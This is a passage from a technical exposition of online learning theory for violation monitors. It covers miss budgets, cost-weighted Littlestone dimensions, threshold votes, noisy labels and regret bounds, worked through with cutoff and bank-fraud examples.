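Suppose at least N(m, k) cutoffs survive. The adversary presents a score that exactly N(m − 1, k − 1) of them flag. It can always do this because the surviving cutoffs form an unbroken run. If the monitor lets the case pass, the adversary calls it a violation, so N(m − 1, k − 1) cutoffs survive and the monitor has k − 1 misses left. If the monitor flags the case, the adversary calls it safe, so at least N(m − 1, k) cutoffs survive and the monitor still has k misses left. Either way, the monitor has made one error and enough cutoffs remain to force m − 1 more. Once the monitor has no misses left, the adversary raises the score gradually, as it does against the zero-miss rule, so that just one surviving cutoff flags each case.

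With 1,024 cutoffs and one allowed miss, the adversary can open with a score of 44. If the monitor wrongly passes the case, 44 cutoffs remain and no more misses are allowed, but the adversary can still force 43 false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags it, 980 cutoffs remain and the adversary can force 43 more errors. These risks are equal, so the optimal algorithm flags the case. At a score of 43, passing risks only 42 more errors while flagging still risks 43, so the algorithm passes the case.

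A new monitor with one permitted miss therefore starts by flagging scores of 44 and above. The starting threshold is 154 with two permitted misses, 232 with three, and 512 with nine, which matches a majority vote that flags ties. With no permitted misses, the monitor flags everything. When few misses are permitted, the monitor flags a case even if a large majority of the rules classify it as safe, but a single rule's vote to flag is enough only when no misses are permitted.

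The same numbers come up in the egg-dropping puzzle, which Sayedi and colleagues linked to their problem. A player with a few identical eggs must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, using as few drops as possible. A floor corresponds to a score and a broken egg to a violation. With k + 1 eggs, m drops can tell apart N(m, k) possible answers. With a single egg the player must go up one floor at a time, just as the adversary does against a monitor with no misses left. When no whole number m fits exactly, the number of drops rounds up and the number of errors rounds down, because the player picks floors to finish quickly and the adversary picks scores to prolong the game. In a building of 1,023 floors, two eggs may need 45 drops, whereas the monitor with one miss makes at most 44 errors.

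A majority vote that flags on ties can miss nine violations on the 1,024 cutoffs. The table shows that allowing only five misses still guarantees the same limit of ten errors in total, but allowing four does not.

### Other shapes of the frontier

Plotting SC(H, k) against k gives the trade-off frontier of a class H. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for every class, this curve never rises as k grows, never drops below the Littlestone dimension, and equals the Littlestone dimension once k reaches that dimension. Within those limits, its shape varies a great deal, as these examples show.

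| Class | No misses | Budgets in between | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sets among 40 crossings | 40 | (none) | 40, from k = 0 |
| One violation among 1,024 cases | 1,023 | (none) | 1, from k = 1 |
| 1,024 cutoffs | 1,023 | 44, 18, 12, 11 | 10, from k = 5 |
| Five checks, each with one violation among 100 cases | 495 | 397, 299, 201, 103 | 5, from k = 5 |
| Ten violations among 30 cases, one among 1,000 others | 1,019 | 21 for k = 1 to 10 | 11, from k = 11 |
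| Hidden direction in ten dimensions | no finite bound | no finite bound for k = 1 to 8 | 9, from k = 9 |

When exactly one of n cases is a violation, allowing the monitor one miss reduces the total number of mistakes from n − 1 to 1, because the monitor can then follow the majority vote. If instead exactly one case is safe and the rest are violations, allowing a miss doesn't lower the total. The zero-miss monitor flags every case until its first false alarm, which identifies the rule. The two classes have the same number of rules and the same Littlestone dimension, so a designer can't use either measure to decide whether a miss is worth allowing.

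With several independent checks of the first kind, the total number of errors falls linearly as more misses are permitted. If there are five checks, each hiding one violation among 100 cases, each permitted miss lets the monitor settle one check with a single error instead of 99 false alarms, which is 98 fewer errors. The fifth miss removes as many errors as the first, whereas with the cutoffs the second miss already removes far fewer. A designer who stopped after one miss because the cutoff curve flattens so early would leave 392 avoidable errors.

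#### A curve with three levels

Balcan and colleagues also combine two layers of cases with different proportions of violations. In the first layer, exactly b of n cases are violations. In the second, usually much larger, exactly one of n′ cases is. They assume that n is at least 2b + 1 and n′ at least n − 2b + 2. The frontier then has three levels:

- (n − b) + (n′ − 1) when k = 0;
- (n − b) + 1 when k is from 1 to b;
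- b + 1 when k is b + 1 or more.

Suppose a bank's monitor watches 30 internal accounts, ten of them fraudulent, and 1,000 external accounts, one of them fraudulent. The monitor is given these counts but not which accounts are fraudulent. With no misses allowed, it can raise false alarms on all 20 honest internal accounts and all 999 honest external ones.

Allowing one miss removes nearly all of this. The monitor lets new external accounts pass, which risks one miss, and keeps flagging new internal accounts, which can cause up to 20 false alarms, for a total of at most 21 mistakes.

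Allowing the next nine misses does not help the monitor. On the internal accounts, the adversary can declare every account the monitor passes fraudulent and every account it flags honest, until there have been either 20 false alarms or ten misses. A monitor that makes fewer than ten misses there still raises all 20 false alarms, in addition to its misses. If it is allowed ten misses and makes them all there, it has none left for the external accounts, where the adversary can then force 999 false alarms.

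The total does not fall again until the budget reaches 11 misses, when it drops to 11. The monitor then lets every new account pass, and all 11 of its errors can be misses. Compared with a budget of one, this avoids 20 false alarms but lets ten more frauds through, which few banks would want. Minimising the total number of errors therefore gives the wrong monitor here, and a budget of one is much better.

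#### No finite bound until the last miss

In the most extreme example, all but the last of the permitted misses are useless. Each case gives the monitor some known vectors in d-dimensional space and one new vector. The new vector is safe if it is a combination of the known vectors and a hidden vector v, which is the same in every case. The monitor has to learn the direction of v. (This is not the subspace class of the previous section, where the safe vectors themselves formed one fixed subspace.)

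The plane, d = 2, is the simplest case. Suppose the known vectors all lie on one line through the origin, and the new vector lies off it. If v also lies off the line, then v and the line together span the plane, so the new vector is safe. If v lies along the line, all combinations of v and the known vectors stay on the line, so the new vector is a violation. The correct label therefore depends only on whether v lies along that line. This is the same problem as the single hidden violation, except that the violation can be at any of infinitely many lines. The zero-miss monitor can raise false alarms forever, because each one rules out only one direction for v. A single miss reveals the direction of v, and the monitor can then label every later case of this type correctly.

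In d dimensions, the known vectors can span a hyperplane, a subspace of dimension d − 1. A false alarm shows only that v lies outside that hyperplane. Because finitely many hyperplanes cannot cover the space, the adversary can present new ones indefinitely. A miss shows that v lies inside the hyperplane, which leaves the same problem in one fewer dimension. The monitor thus needs d − 1 misses to narrow the space to a single line. Balcan and colleagues prove that SC(H, k) is infinite for every k ≤ d − 2 and equals d − 1 for every k ≥ d − 1.

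In ten dimensions, a monitor with a budget of eight misses can still raise any number of false alarms, but one with a budget of nine makes at most nine errors in total, counting both misses and false alarms. A designer who raised the budget one miss at a time would see no improvement until the ninth.

### What the 1992 strategy had already achieved

The trade-off is much older than these frontiers. Helmbold and colleagues describe their 1992 strategy, which assumes full feedback, as exactly optimal from one perspective, "including constants". They used it to build a general-purpose learner for apple tasting and nearly optimal learners for particular classes, such as conjunctions and disjunctions of n yes-or-no features.

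A monitor's designer could therefore have traded misses for false alarms in a principled way decades ago. The 1992 bounds for apple tasting assume a full-feedback learner with given limits on misses and on false alarms. The SC-Littlestone dimension makes it possible to determine from the class itself what limits such a learner can guarantee. The 2026 paper uses this dimension to compute whole frontiers between misses and false alarms, and extends them to verifiers that must locate the first faulty step.

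Counting misses and false alarms separately, as the older work did, also gives designers a choice that the frontier does not show. The SC-Littlestone dimension adds permitted misses to false alarms and minimises the sum, but a designer who has already accepted k misses may care only about the false alarms. For 1,024 cutoffs, the egg-dropping argument still works when only false alarms count. The fewest a monitor can guarantee is then the largest f for which C(f + k + 1, k + 1) ≤ 1,024. This gives 43 false alarms with one permitted miss, 16 with two, 10 with three, 7 with four and 6 with five. The total number of errors cannot go below ten however many misses are permitted, but the number of false alarms keeps falling and reaches three with ten permitted misses.

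## Minimising total cost when a miss costs more than a false alarm

Under a miss budget, each miss counts as one error, the same as a false alarm, until the budget is used up, and then no more misses are allowed. Many organisations can instead assign a cost to each miss. The *cost ratio* C is the cost of a miss when a false alarm costs 1. If a missed fraud costs a bank $500 and a needless review costs it $5, C is 100. The aim is to minimise the total cost, M+ + C·M−, on the worst realizable sequence.

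The two simplest monitors can both incur a much higher total cost than the best possible monitor. On the 1,024 cutoffs with C = 100, a majority vote that passes ties can miss ten violations, at a cost of 1,000. The zero-miss rule can raise 1,023 false alarms, at a cost of 1,023. The best possible monitor's cost never exceeds 141.

### A vote with a lower threshold

Lowering the majority vote's threshold closes most of that gap. The monitor flags a case when at least a fraction θ of the version space flags it, where θ can be well below one half. Setting θ = 1/2 gives the majority vote that flags ties, and setting θ = 1/|H| gives the zero-miss rule.

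A false alarm means that at least a fraction θ of the surviving rules flagged a safe case. The monitor strikes them all, which leaves at most 1 − θ of the rules. A miss means that fewer than θ of the rules flagged a violation, and only those rules survive. At least one rule must survive to the end, so |H| (1 − θ)^M+ θ^M− ≥ 1. Taking logarithms gives

M+ ln(1/(1 − θ)) + M− ln(1/θ) ≤ ln|H|.

The right-hand side works like a fixed allowance from which the adversary pays for errors. When θ is small, a false alarm uses up very little of the allowance and a miss uses up a lot. The adversary does best by spending it on whichever error costs the monitor more per unit, so the total cost is at most

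ln|H| × max{1/ln(1/(1 − θ)), C/ln(1/θ)}.

Lowering θ raises the first term and reduces the second, so the bound is lowest where the two are equal, at θ = (1 − θ)^C. For C = 100 this gives θ ≈ 0.0334, so the monitor flags a case when at least about one rule in thirty flags it. The bound is then just under 204, which means the total cost, a whole number, is at most 203. An adversary can force this total with the 1,024 cutoffs. Three false alarms reduce them to 923, a miss then leaves 30, and a second miss leaves one.

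A designer who doesn't want to solve the equation can set θ = (ln C)/C. For C above e (about 2.72) the total cost is then at most

C ln|H| / (ln C − ln ln C),

which is 225 in the example. Either way the cost is of order (C/log C) log|H|, whereas the majority vote can cost C log₂|H|. Balcan and colleagues credit the C/log C bound to the journal version of Littlestone and Long's work on loss constraints, which has Helmbold as a third author.

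The improvement over a majority vote is only a factor of about log C, which isn't enough when C is very large. With C = 1,000, the bound for the 1,024 cutoffs is 1,319, so the zero-miss rule has the better guarantee.

The final miss in the adversary's attack shows that the threshold is flawed because the vote counts the remaining rules but does not account for how costly they are to learn. When thirty cutoffs remain, the adversary presents a case that only one of them flags. One in thirty is just below 0.0334, so the monitor lets the case pass and risks a cost of 100. Flagging every disputed case from that point on would have cost at most 29.

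### The dimension with prices on its edges

Balcan and colleagues replace the count of rules with a dimension that accounts for the weight of each kind of mistake. In a mistake tree, they give each V edge (a miss) weight C and each S edge (a false alarm) weight 1. The *WSC-Littlestone dimension* of H, written WSC(H), is the largest W for which H shatters a tree where every path from top to bottom has total weight at least W. (The W in the name stands for "weighted".) At C = 1, it is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

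Here is a tree for scores 1 to 5 and cutoffs 1 to 6 when a miss costs 3.

```
                  score 2
            V, 3 /       \ S, 1
          score 1         score 3
      V, 3 /  \ S, 1   V, 3 /  \ S, 1
cutoff    1    2           3    score 4
                            V, 3 /  \ S, 1
                                4    score 5
                                 V, 3 /  \ S, 1
                                     5    6
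```

The paths to cutoffs 1 to 6 weigh 6, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 4, so the adversary can always force a cost of at least 4. No tree for these six cutoffs guarantees the adversary more. The tree leans to the right because it takes several S edges to add as much cost as one V edge. On the same six cutoffs, the zero-miss rule can cost 5 and the majority vote 6.

With H₀ again standing for the surviving rules that pass a case and H₁ for those that flag it, the dimension satisfies the recursion

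WSC(H) = the largest value, over all disputed cases, of min{1 + WSC(H₀), C + WSC(H₁)},

with WSC(H) = 0 when all the rules agree on every case. The optimal algorithm follows directly from it.

1. If all the surviving rules agree on the case, predict what they predict.
2. Otherwise compute 1 + WSC(H₀), the most that a wrong flag could end up costing, and C + WSC(H₁), the most that a wrong pass could end up costing.
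3. Flag the case if the first number is less than or equal to the second. Otherwise let it pass.
4. When the true label arrives, discard the rules that disagree with it.

This works because the cost so far plus the dimension of the current version space starts at WSC(H) and never rises. After a correct prediction, the monitor incurs no cost and the dimension, like the earlier ones, cannot rise. After an error, the cost of the error plus the new dimension equals the smaller of the two numbers in step 2. That number cannot exceed the old dimension, because otherwise joining the heaviest trees for H₀ and H₁ under the current case would give a tree heavier than the definition allows. The total cost is therefore at most WSC(H) on any realizable sequence.

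No deterministic monitor can guarantee a lower total cost, because the adversary can follow the heaviest tree and make the monitor incur the cost of every edge. For some infinite classes, the adversary may only be able to force costs arbitrarily close to WSC(H). Balcan and colleagues note that the proof is in the spirit of earlier work on online regression, where errors also vary in size.

Randomising can lower the expected cost below this dimension. Filmus and colleagues' result for randomised monitors weights both errors equally, but a simple class shows how much randomising can help when their costs differ. Suppose exactly one of 101 cases is a violation and C = 100. A deterministic monitor's worst-case cost is 100. A monitor that passes each new case with a suitably chosen probability has an expected cost of at most C(1 − (C/(C + 1))¹⁰⁰), which is about 63. However, it has a real chance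 of a miss on each new case, which a designer may dislike for reasons the total cost leaves out.

### The cutoffs at different prices

For cutoffs, the recursion reduces to counting. Let R(w) be the smallest number of cutoffs with which an adversary can force a cost of w. Forcing no cost takes one cutoff, so R(w) = 1 when w is zero or negative. To force more, the adversary presents a score that divides the cutoffs into two groups. The cutoffs that flag the case must be numerous enough to force a further w − C after a miss, and the others must be numerous enough to force a further w − 1 after a false alarm. Hence

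R(w) = R(w − 1) + R(w − C).

With C = 100, R(w) rises by one at a time up to R(100) = 101 and faster after that. The example has 1,024 cutoffs, which is between R(141) = 1,003 and R(142) = 1,046, so the optimal worst-case cost is exactly 141.

The optimal monitor starts by flagging scores of 42 and above. If it wrongly passes a score of 41, then 41 cutoffs remain, and the total cost can reach 100 + 40 = 140. Wrongly flagging that score could bring the total to 141, so the monitor passes it. At a score of 42, the worst-case total is 141 either way, and the monitor flags. Once 101 or fewer cutoffs remain, flagging every disputed case costs at most 100, which is no more than a single miss, so the monitor flags them all. The first miss always leaves 41 or fewer cutoffs, so the monitor misses at most one violation in total, even without a miss budget.

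A monitor with a miss budget of one does almost as well. It makes at most 44 errors, at most one of them a miss, so its total cost is at most 100 + 43 = 143. The table compares worst-case costs on the 1,024 cutoffs for four values of the cost of a miss. The threshold vote row gives the bound derived above, and the budget row uses the budget with the lowest worst-case cost at each value.

| Method | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
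|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, passing ties | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Zero-miss rule | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Threshold vote | 10 | 38 | 203 | 1,319 |
| Best miss budget | 10 (k = 5) | 36 (k = 2) | 143 (k = 1) | 1,023 (k = 0) |
| Optimal | 10 | 34 | 141 | 1,005 |

The same recurrence limits the dimension of every other finite class. Balcan and colleagues use it to count the paths, R(w), that a tree needs for every path to weigh at least w. Each path needs a different rule, so a class with |H| rules has dimension at most the largest w with R(w) ≤ |H|. Cutoff classes reach this limit, so they are again the worst classes of their size.

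For large w, R(w) grows in proportion to r^w, where 1/r + 1/r^C = 1. Substituting 1 − θ for 1/r gives the equation used to balance the threshold vote. The order (C/log C) log|H| is therefore the best possible for cutoffs, and further algebra shows that the threshold vote's bound exceeds the optimum by at most C, the cost of one miss. The vote may be close enough to optimal for a designer with a large class and limited computing time, since it only has to count rules.

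### Prices for the other classes

The size of a class gives an upper limit, but many classes cost far less. If L is the Littlestone dimension of H and C is at least 1, then

L ≤ WSC(H) ≤ C·L.

The adversary can always force L errors that cost at least 1 each, and the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most L errors, which cost at most C each. The lowest total cost a learner can guarantee is therefore between L and CL, and the example classes cover this whole range.

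| Class | Littlestone dimension | Optimal worst-case cost | At C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sets among 40 crossings | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One violation among 1,024 cases | 1 | min(C, 1,023) | 100 |
| 1,024 cutoffs | 10 | from the recurrence | 141 |
| Five checks, each with one violation among 100 cases | 5 | 5 × min(C, 99) | 495 |
| Ten violations among 30 cases, one among 1,000 others | 11 | min(10C, 20) + min(C, 999) | 120 |
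| Hidden direction in ten dimensions | 9 | 9C | 900 |

The puzzle is at the bottom of the range because no other deterministic monitor can guarantee fewer errors there than the zero-miss rule. Risking a miss therefore gains nothing for any C above 1. On the cutoffs, by contrast, allowing no misses at C = 100 raises the worst-case cost from 141 to 1,023.

With one violation hidden among n cases, the worst-case cost is min(C, n − 1), because the monitor can either risk the one miss or raise up to n − 1 false alarms. The optimal algorithm can switch from the first option to the second as it rules out cases. With 1,024 cases and C = 100, it begins by letting new cases pass. If the first 923 turn out to be safe, 101 candidates remain, and it flags every new case from then on. Clearing the rest now takes at most 100 false alarms, so risking a miss is no longer worthwhile. If the monitor were instead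 allowed one miss at no cost, it would keep passing new cases until two candidates were left.

#### The bank's two groups of accounts

Weighting each error by its cost also solves a problem with minimising total errors. For the bank with 30 internal and 1,000 external accounts, minimising total errors led to a monitor that could miss all 11 frauds to avoid 20 false alarms.

When misses have a price, the best worst-case cost has three regimes:

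- 11C when C is at most 2;
- 20 + C when C is between 2 and 999;
- 1,019 when C is at least 999.

In the middle regime, the monitor flags every new internal account and starts by letting new external accounts pass. This is the sensible monitor from the previous section, which misses at most one violation, and it is the best choice for nearly any plausible C. The monitor switches to flagging new internal accounts at C = 2, where 20 false alarms cost as much as ten misses. It switches to flagging new external accounts at C = 999, where 999 false alarms cost as much as one miss.

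The two terms add. Balcan and colleagues prove that this holds whenever a class consists of independent parts, because the monitor can run a separate copy of the optimal algorithm on each part, and its total cost is the sum of the costs on the parts. A miss budget doesn't split this way because the parts share it, so an adversary can make the monitor use it up on one part and then attack another.

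The costs of the five independent checks add, and each check costs min(C, 99), so the monitor treats all five alike. At C = 98 it risks a miss on every check and may miss five violations, while at C = 99 it risks none. No value of C makes the monitor risk exactly one or two misses, although a budget of one or two misses does.

### Constraints on both counts

A designer can use either a price or a budget to specify which pairs (M+, M−) are acceptable. The price requirement M+ + 100M− ≤ 141 limits a weighted sum of the two counts, while the budget M− ≤ 1 limits M− alone. Littlestone and Long's 1993 framework covers both because it allows a general constraint on the two counts, and its applications include learners that must satisfy linear inequalities in M+ and M−. A designer can therefore impose a price and a budget together, or make the limit on false alarms depend on whether the monitor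 has missed a violation.

The same reasoning as before shows whether such a constraint is achievable. On each disputed case, the monitor needs at least one prediction that would leave it a solvable problem if wrong. A wrong flag leaves the rules in H₀ and one fewer false alarm allowed, while a wrong pass leaves the rules in H₁ and one fewer miss allowed. If neither prediction works on some disputed case, the constraint is unachievable.

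The cutoffs show why the extra freedom is useful. The optimal monitor for C = 100 can finish with one miss and 41 false alarms, or with no misses and 141 false alarms. Both outcomes cost 141, but the second has over three times as many false alarms as a monitor with a budget of one miss can ever raise.

Suppose the designer allows one miss and sets separate limits on false alarms for when a miss occurs and when none does. Let b be the limit when a miss occurs. After j false alarms, the monitor can pass any case that at most b − j + 1 cutoffs flag, because if passing it is a miss, the zero-miss rule can handle those remaining cutoffs without exceeding b. The monitor flags all other cases, so the next false alarm eliminates at least b − j + 2 cutoffs. Adding up these eliminations gives the lowest achievable limit when no miss occurs.

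| False alarms if one miss occurs | False alarms if no miss occurs | Worst-case cost at C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| at most 41 | at most 120 | 141 |
| at most 42 | at most 77 | 142 |
| at most 43 | at most 40 | 143 |

Accepting a worst-case cost of 143 instead of 141 reduces the false alarms in a life with no misses from 120 to 40. Most designers would make that trade, because the violation the monitor might miss may never occur. Minimising only the worst-case cost would rule it out.

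Some tasks have more than two kinds of error. For example, a verifier can correctly reject a chain of reasoning but blame the wrong step. In an alternative model, Balcan and colleagues give this error its own penalty, which is no higher than the penalty for accepting faulty reasoning. The adversary's best response to a prediction may then involve more than the two options in the trees above.

### A price or a hard limit

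Assigning a cost to each miss and limiting the number of misses differ most in their results for the hidden-direction class. In ten dimensions, a monitor limited to eight misses can raise any number of false alarms. If each miss instead costs C, the worst-case total cost is 9C. More generally, Balcan and colleagues show that the worst-case total cost in d dimensions is (d − 1)C for any C of at least 1.

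Both results come from the same hyperplane cases, in which a false alarm leaves the problem as hard as before and only a miss reduces its dimension. When misses are limited by a budget, a monitor that has used it up must keep flagging forever. If each miss adds to the total cost instead, the monitor can always allow another, and after nine misses it has identified the hidden direction.

The finite total is less reassuring than it looks, because the optimal monitor is not cautious here, no matter how high the miss cost C is. Wrongly passing the first hyperplane case costs C and leaves a problem worth 8C, for a total of 9C. Wrongly flagging it costs 1 and leaves a problem still worth 9C, for a total of 9C + 1. Raising C from 100 to 100 million therefore increases the total, but the optimal monitor still passes the case. If false alarms cost nothing, the monitor could flag everything at no cost,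 but any positive false-alarm cost, however small, brings back the nine possible misses.

All this assumes that cases keep coming. If a monitor will run on only 500 cases, flagging all of them costs at most 500, well below the 900 that the optimal monitor could incur from nine misses at C = 100. A designer who knows roughly how long the monitor will run should make this comparison before accepting nine misses.

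For a finite class, a high enough miss cost C rules out misses. If the zero-miss rule raises at most F false alarms on the class, the optimal algorithm never risks a miss once C is at least F. But F can be very large. C must reach 1,023 for the cutoffs and 999,999 for one violation hidden among a million cases. At lower values of C, the guarantee is that M− is at most WSC(H)/C. For a finite class, this bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/log C in the worst case, so doubling C does little to reduce the number of misses the theory permits. If the requirement is "at most one miss", it is better to state it as a constraint than to search for a value of C that happens to produce it.

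Assigning a cost to misses, instead of setting a budget for them, guarantees a total cost of at most C·L whenever the Littlestone dimension L is finite. Too small a budget can leave a monitor with no guarantee on its false alarms. Using a cost also lets the monitor adjust its caution as the version space shrinks, as it does when it stops taking risks on the last 101 cases.

The weakness of minimising total cost is that somebody has to supply C, and estimates of rare harms are often wrong by a large factor. For the cutoffs, underestimating C adds little to the worst-case cost. A monitor tuned to C = 100 misses at most once, and if it does miss, it raises at most 41 false alarms. If a miss really costs 1,000, the monitor's total cost is at most 1,041, compared with an optimum of 1,005. The threshold vote does worse, since its two misses and three false alarms would then cost 2,003. Overestimating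 C can lead to many more false alarms than necessary. If a miss really costs 10, the optimal monitor for C = 100 can raise 141 false alarms when a total cost of 34 was achievable.

Some designers may prefer to limit the average rate of misses, for example to one per thousand cases, which is a different problem from limiting their lifetime count. Mannor and Tsitsiklis, in *Online Learning with Constraints*, study a decision maker who maximises average reward while keeping other averages within limits. In general, she cannot match the reward of someone who knew nature's choices in advance and obeyed the same limits. She can attain a lower benchmark, the convex hull of the reward-in-hindsight function, and with a single constraint no strategy can guarantee a higher one.

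Putting a price on a miss works well when an organisation can compensate for it, as a bank can by refunding a customer. A miss that nobody can undo may have no meaningful price, and a later section covers objectives for which no finite C is right. The guarantees here also assume that some candidate rule fits every label. If none does, the monitor's cost has no fixed upper bound, and it is natural to compare it with the cost of the best rule in hindsight.

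## When no candidate rule is always right

Every bound so far assumes a realizable sequence. A single wrong label, or a true definition missing from H, is enough to break that assumption. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) treats these as two views of the same problem, in which either an adversary alters some true labels or the labels are true and no candidate fits them all. The choice of view matters a great deal for a monitor that must avoid misses.

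### One wrong label

In the cutoff example, if the true cutoff is 300, the zero-miss monitor correctly flags a case scoring 700. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly marks that case safe. The monitor then eliminates every cutoff from 1 to 700, including the true one. From then on it passes every score up to 700, so it misses every violation scoring between 300 and 700. If people review only what the monitor flags, nobody ever corrects the error. With full feedback, the next such violation contradicts the earlier label, so no cutoff remains and the algorithm cannot make a prediction.

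The opposite mistake does less harm here. If a reviewer marks a safe case scoring 200 as a violation, the monitor raises needless alarms on scores from 200 to 299 and misses no violations. But in the class with one hidden violation, the same mistake leaves only one candidate rule, which is wrong, so the monitor misses the real violation.

If wrong labels are the only problem and there are at most r of them, the monitor can discard a rule only after it disagrees with r + 1 labels, and flag any case that a remaining rule flags. The true rule disagrees with at most r labels, so it is never discarded and the monitor never misses a real violation. Each false alarm with a correct label adds a disagreement to at least one wrong rule, and a wrong rule is discarded after r + 1 disagreements. At most r more false alarms can have wrong labels, so the total is at most (r + 1)(|H| − 1) + r. For the 1,024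 cutoffs, one wrong label raises this limit from 1,023 to 2,047.

Patience doesn't help if the labels are true and the best rule is wrong on up to r cases. Suppose the only candidate is "everything is safe", with at most r exceptions. A monitor allowed fewer than r misses can never rule out another exception, so once it has used up its misses it must flag every new case from then on. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove the corresponding result for programs that may abstain, and show that randomising does not avoid it.

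A budget of at least r restores a finite bound. Counting paths as in the realizable case, the total number of errors is at most the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H| × (C(m, 0) + … + C(m, r)).

With 1,024 rules and one exception, a budget of one miss gives 2,047 errors, a budget of two gives 78, and a budget of three gives 29. Without the exception, the figures were 44, 18 and 12. Adding one miss to the budget therefore reduces errors far more when there is an exception, because the exception may use up the first miss.

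### Regret

All these bounds require knowing r in advance, and they are of little use when even the best rule errs thousands of times. The usual alternative is to bound *regret*, the monitor's total cost minus that of the best single candidate rule in hindsight. Costs are now measured against the labels that arrive, with a miss still costing C and a false alarm 1.

A deterministic monitor cannot keep its regret low. Suppose one candidate rule flags everything, another flags nothing, and the adversary always announces the opposite of the monitor's verdict. If the monitor makes F false alarms and M misses, its loss is F + CM. The rule that flags everything has a loss of F and the rule that flags nothing has a loss of CM, so the monitor's loss is the sum of theirs. Its regret is therefore the larger of F and CM, which over T cases is at least T × C/(C + 1). For a million cases and C = 100, that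 is about 990,000.

The monitor has to flip coins that the adversary can't foresee. The standard method is *exponential weights*:

1. Give each of the N rules a weight of 1.
2. Flag a case with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by rules that flag it.
3. When the label arrives, multiply the weight of each rule that would have missed a violation by e^(−ηC), and of each rule that would have raised a false alarm by e^(−η).

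The number η sets how quickly the monitor lowers a rule's weight as the rule's losses add up. A rule with total loss L so far has weight e^(−ηL), so the monitor never discards a rule completely.

The regret bound comes from following the total weight W. It starts at N and ends no lower than e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is the cost of the best rule. In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−η × cost) over the rules. Since every cost lies between 0 and C, Hoeffding's lemma says that this factor is at most exp(−ηc + η²C²/8), where c is the weighted average cost. But c is also the monitor's expected cost in that round. Multiplying over T rounds and taking logarithms gives

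−ηL\* ≤ ln N − η × (expected total cost) + η²C²T/8,

and therefore

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηC²T/8.

The two terms on the right are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T)/C, which gives

regret ≤ C√(T ln N / 2).

Regret per case thus falls towards zero as T grows. For a million cases, 1,024 rules and C = 100, the regret bound is about 186,000, or 0.19 per case. The bound looks much worse when counted in misses, because it allows about 1,862 more than the best rule makes.

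Regret also can't be used to tell which errors the monitor makes. Suppose C = 100, so that one missed violation counts as much as 100 false alarms. If the best rule raises 50,000 false alarms and misses nothing, a monitor that raises no false alarms but misses 500 violations has zero regret. A designer who chose C = 100 accepted this trade in principle, but may not have had such an outcome in mind.

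The bound is also looser than it needs to be for a monitor, because most cases are safe. In a round with a safe case, no rule's cost exceeds 1, so the term C²/8 in the proof becomes 1/8. With V violations and S safe cases, and η chosen to suit, the bound becomes √((C²V + S) ln N / 2). If 1,000 of the million cases are violations, that is about 6,174, or 62 misses. (That is still 6% of the violations.)

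### A best rule with a low cost

The square root of T is pessimistic if one candidate is nearly right. The cost in each round lies between 0 and C, and the curve e^(−ηx) lies below the straight line joining its values at those two ends. Using that line instead of Hoeffding's lemma gives

expected total cost ≤ (ηC·L\* + C ln N) / (1 − e^(−ηC)).

If the designer knows that L\* is at most some number B and chooses η accordingly, this becomes

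regret ≤ √(2CB ln N) + C ln N.

The number of cases no longer appears in the bound. The bound is also useful when no rule is good, provided that one candidate flags everything. That candidate loses at most 1 per case, so B is at most T. The lowest of the 1,024 cutoffs already flags everything, and in other classes the designer can add such a rule with almost no drawback.

| What the designer knows (C = 100, a million cases, 1,024 rules) | Bound on regret | The same in misses |
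|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186,165 | 1,862 |
| One candidate flags everything | 37,926 | 379 |
| Only 1,000 cases are violations | 6,174 | 62 |
| The best rule costs at most 1,000 | 1,871 | 19 |
| Some rule is always right | 693 | 7 |

The last row shows how much weaker the guarantee becomes without the assumption that some rule is always right. Under that assumption, the threshold vote from the previous section guarantees 203 on this class, and the optimal monitor guarantees 141.

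No algorithm can eliminate the square-root term from the regret. Suppose the adversary labels each case a violation at random with probability 1/101. Flagging and passing then have the same expected cost, so every monitor has an expected cost of about 990,000 over a million cases. By chance, either "flag everything" or "flag nothing" will usually do better than this, and the better of the two costs about 3,990 less on average. Every monitor therefore has an expected regret of at least about the cost of 40 misses, and this regret grows with the square root of the number of cases.

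#### What randomising buys

When missed violations and false alarms count equally, the best achievable error bounds are known almost exactly. Filmus and colleagues consider a class of rules with Littlestone dimension d, in which the best rule errs at most r times. The lowest expected number of errors that a randomised monitor can guarantee is r plus a term of order √(rd) + d. For a deterministic monitor, the lowest number it can guarantee is about 2r, plus terms of at most the same order.

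Their optimal algorithms are versions of the Standard Optimal Algorithm that track how many more errors each rule is allowed to make. An adversary's tree may now have paths that contradict every rule, as long as each path contradicts at least one rule no more than r times.

With two rules that always disagree, the values are exact. A deterministic monitor can make 2r + 1 errors, because each of its errors charges only one of the two rules. For a randomised monitor, Filmus and colleagues find

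r + (r + ½) × C(2r, r)/4^r.

If the better rule errs ten times, the randomised monitor makes 11.9 expected errors, compared with 21 for the deterministic monitor. If the better rule errs 100 times, the figures are 105.7 and 201. Randomising removes most of the errors that a deterministic monitor adds to the better rule's own.

Filmus and colleagues show that most of these errors can come early, since an adversary can force nearly all of them in about twice as many cases as the expected number of errors. They also give an algorithm that doesn't need r in advance and makes only slightly more errors. They note that exponential weights is not quite optimal, because it always predicts with a weighted average of the rules.

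Randomising also roughly halves the guaranteed upper bound on cost when the two errors have different costs. A designer who doesn't want chance to decide whether a violation gets through can instead have the monitor flag a case whenever at least half of the weight favours flagging. Whenever this deterministic monitor errs, the randomised one had at least an even chance of making the same error. The deterministic monitor's cost is therefore at most twice the randomised monitor's expected cost, for any C. If the best rule costs 1,000, the upper bound is about 2,871 with randomising and about 5,741 without it.

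### Limits on error rates

A monitor can have low regret and still miss many violations, so a designer may want to cap the miss rate and minimise false alarms under that cap. No monitor can in general do as well under such a cap as someone who knew the answers in advance (see the previous section).

The reason is easiest to see in a small game, a counterexample from *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009). In monitoring terms, the operator must choose a lenient or strict setting before knowing whether the day is quiet or bad. The reward represents time saved on reviews. The penalty is +1 on a day when the miss rate exceeds the permitted rate and −1 on a day when it stays below, and the long-run average penalty must not be above zero.

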